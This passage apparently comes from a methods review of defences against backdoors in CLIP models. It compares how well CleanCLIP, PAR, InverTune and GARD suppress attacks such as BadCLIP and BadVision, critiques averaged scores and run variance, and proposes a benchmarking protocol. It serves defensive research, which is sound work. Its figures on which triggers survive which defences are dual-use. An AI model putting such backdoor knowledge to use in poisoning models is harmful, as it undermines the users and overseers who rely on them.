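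Wang and colleagues removed one difference by giving every defence the same 20,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 20 from each class. They cleaned the same ViT-B/32 models as in their main comparison. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, from both experiments.

| Attack | CleanCLIP, 500,000 web pairs | CleanCLIP, 20,000 photographs | PAR, 500,000 web pairs | PAR, 20,000 photographs | InverTune, 50,000 photographs | InverTune, 20,000 photographs |
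|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 31.46 | 99.79 | 41.16 | 97.95 | 6.10 | 7.91 |
| Blended | 0.12 | 33.40 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.98 | 2.59 |
| SIG | 7.96 | 90.95 | 43.16 | 80.07 | 9.91 | 9.63 |
| BadEncoder | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0.07 | 25.71 | 0.49 | 7.12 |
| BadCLIP | 77.48 | 99.92 | 19.59 | 99.86 | 4.70 | 4.19 |
| BadVision | 18.35 | 80.79 | 11.81 | 77.71 | 55.70 | 52.16 |

With the photographs, CleanCLIP and PAR did far worse against most of the attacks and had almost no effect on BadCLIP. InverTune's results hardly changed except against BadEncoder. GARD's results are the same because it had already used these photographs in the main comparison.

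The test shows that CleanCLIP and PAR, with these settings, are poor choices for a defender who has only 20,000 labelled photographs. It is weaker evidence about which method is better in general, because the smaller set also reduced the number of updates and the variety of the captions. CleanCLIP and PAR still made ten passes, so their updates fell from about 78,000 to about 3,100. With so few updates at a low learning rate, PAR may never have moved the embeddings as far as its threshold requires. The captions changed from varied web text to 1,000 versions of "a photo of a" followed by a class name, which leaves little text for CleanCLIP's word-level changes to vary.

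Methods that use the same amount of data can still need different amounts of computing time. On a single RTX 4090 graphics card, Wang and colleagues needed 215 minutes for CleanCLIP with 500,000 pairs, 148 for PAR, 93 for InverTune and 42.5 for GARD. If CleanCLIP's running time is proportional to the amount of data, it would take about nine minutes with 20,000 photographs, roughly a fifth as long as GARD, which repeatedly searches for perturbations. A fairer test would give every method the same photographs and computing time, and tune the learning rate and number of passes separately for each.

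Wang and colleagues' retrieval experiment is better evidence for GARD, because GARD had only 20,000 CC3M pairs, while CleanCLIP and PAR had 500,000 from the same source. BadCLIP succeeded 1.88% of the time after GARD, 99.32% after CleanCLIP and 99.34% after PAR. The comparison with PAR is still imperfect, because PAR again ran at the reduced learning rate.

### How averages and combined scores hide failures

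After PAR, the same attack succeeded 99.34% of the time in retrieval but only 19.59% of the time on ImageNet. Anyone who looked only at ImageNet would conclude that PAR had removed most of the backdoor.

Differences in scoring account for part of such gaps. Retrieval tests often accept a target caption anywhere among the first five or ten results, which makes it easier for an attack to count as successful. The InverTune paper measured this effect on a BadCLIP model cleaned with a universal perturbation instead of a reconstructed trigger. The attack success rate was 54.33% when the target had to come first and 81.88% when it could be anywhere in the first ten. With the full version of InverTune, the rates were 0.49% and 2.60%. Both differences are much smaller than PAR's gap of almost 80 points.

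Averaging over attacks can also change which defence looks best. These figures come from Wang and colleagues' main comparison on ViT-B/32, averaged over their six attacks:

| Defence | Average ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) | Attack with the highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 22.6 | 77.5 | BadCLIP |
| PAR | 19.3 | 43.2 | SIG |
| InverTune | 13.1 | 55.7 | BadVision |
| GARD | 0.4 | 0.9 | SIG |

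InverTune has a lower average than PAR but a higher worst case. The worst case matters more if attackers can choose the trigger, because they will use BadVision.

An average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. In Chen and colleagues' results, CASCADE's first stage alone had an average attack success rate of 14.00% over nine attacks, against 19.74% for CleanCLIP. Seven of the nine attacks had a success rate of zero against the first stage, but BadCLIP still succeeded 89.27% of the time. Including weak attacks also lowers the average. Two of the attacks in *BadCLIP++*, mmPoison and VLTrojan, succeed less than 3% of the time on ImageNet before any defence, so every defence appears to do well against them.

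Scores that combine attack success and clean accuracy can hide an even worse failure. Suppose a score gives both equal weight, with all rates written as fractions:

$$D=\tfrac12\Bigl[1+(\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}})-(\text{CA}_{\text{before}}-\text{CA}_{\text{after}})\Bigr]$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 100% to 0% without reducing clean accuracy scores 1. In Sun and colleagues' BadCLIP experiment, CleanCLIP reduced attack success from 98.36% to 75.17% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 54.18%, for a score of 0.60. When they ran InverTune without the term that preserves normal behaviour, attack success fell to 0.004% and clean accuracy to 0.12%. The resulting model is useless, but it scores 0.70, well above CleanCLIP.

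Giving accuracy a higher weight would reverse this ranking, but the right weight depends on the user. Someone running a photo-search service might accept an occasional successful attack to keep its accuracy, while someone running a content filter might not. Reporting the two numbers separately lets users choose their own weighting.

### How much do results vary between runs?

Singh and colleagues are unusual in repeating some of their experiments. They ran PAR three times on each of three ResNet-50 backdoors. The attack success rate had a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the striped overlay, 3.1 for BadCLIP and 6.1 for the striped patch. They call this variation marginal, which is true of the overlay but not of the striped patch.

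Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the average. If the results follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 6.1 points gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 58% for PAR's average on the striped patch. For BadCLIP the interval is 23% to 38%. CleanCLIP's 40.1% on that model is just outside this interval, but Singh and colleagues do not report how much CleanCLIP's result varies.

The size of the test set contributes almost nothing to this uncertainty. With about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the sampling error of a 40% attack success rate is only about 0.2 points, so researchers need to repeat the training rather than test on more images.

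Their repeats seem to cover only the cleaning. Planting the same backdoor again with a different random seed would probably add more variation. The differences between targets suggest this extra variation could be large, though changing the target also changed the captions and, for BadCLIP, the patch.

### A protocol for comparing defences

A fair comparison would test every defence on the same poisoned models. Singh and colleagues could show the effect of retuning CleanCLIP only because BadCLIP's poisoned models were publicly available. A shared benchmark could make such tests routine, as Wu and colleagues' *BackdoorBench* has tried to do for ordinary image classifiers. A CLIP benchmark should include both optimised patches and optimised whole-image changes, since a defence can remove the first and miss the second. A reasonable set would be the noise patch, the striped patch, the "Watermarked"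 text, BadCLIP, BadCLIP++ and BadVision, each on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. These 12 models would ideally cover several attack targets.

The developers of each defence should also release their code. Singh and colleagues left several recent defences out of their comparison because no code was available.

Each defence should get the same number of trial settings and the same computing time for tuning. Tuning should use two backdoors that don't appear in the final test, one with a patch trigger and one with a whole-image trigger. The settings should then stay the same for every trigger. Researchers could run the comparison once with a small labelled set and once with a large set of web captions, retuning every defence for each. This would show which methods need a lot of data, without treating a method designed for 250,000 pairs as a failure if it does poorly on the small set.

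Researchers should test each defence at about five strengths, so that readers can compare attack success rates at the same loss of accuracy. For each strength, they should report the average and highest attack success rates across all the backdoors. They should find the highest rate using the same strength for every trigger, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tailor the strength to it.

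A fair comparison would test both clean accuracy and attack success on tasks unlike the cleaning data. For a model cleaned with ImageNet photographs, these should include retrieval on COCO and classification of other kinds of images. Chen and colleagues partly do this by testing on six further classification datasets, including food, pets and cars.

Five runs per setting would be a sensible minimum. With a standard deviation of 6.1 points, five runs narrow the confidence interval from about ±15 points to about ±8. Adaptive attacks would still need a separate test, because a fixed collection of backdoors doesn't change in response to a new defence.

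This programme is feasible. Cleaning 12 models with CleanCLIP, PAR, InverTune and GARD, at five strengths with five runs each, would take about 2,500 hours on one graphics card, based on the running times Wang and colleagues measured. Their server has eight of these cards and could finish in about two weeks, not counting the time for tuning, testing and planting the backdoors.
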